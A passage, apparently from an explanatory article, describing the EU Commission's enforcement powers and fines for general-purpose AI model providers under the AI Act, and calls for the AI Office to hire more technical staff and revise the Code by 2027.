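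Since that date the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the 2023 joint paper, the Act allows a fine for a first breach if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

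How much these powers achieve will depend partly on staff. The AI Office needs people who understand the technology to read the model reports, check claims of similar safety and look for capable models below the compute threshold. Torchio and Goodger urged the Commission to hire more technical experts and compared the AI Office with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees. They also asked for changes to the Code at its next review, due by 2027.
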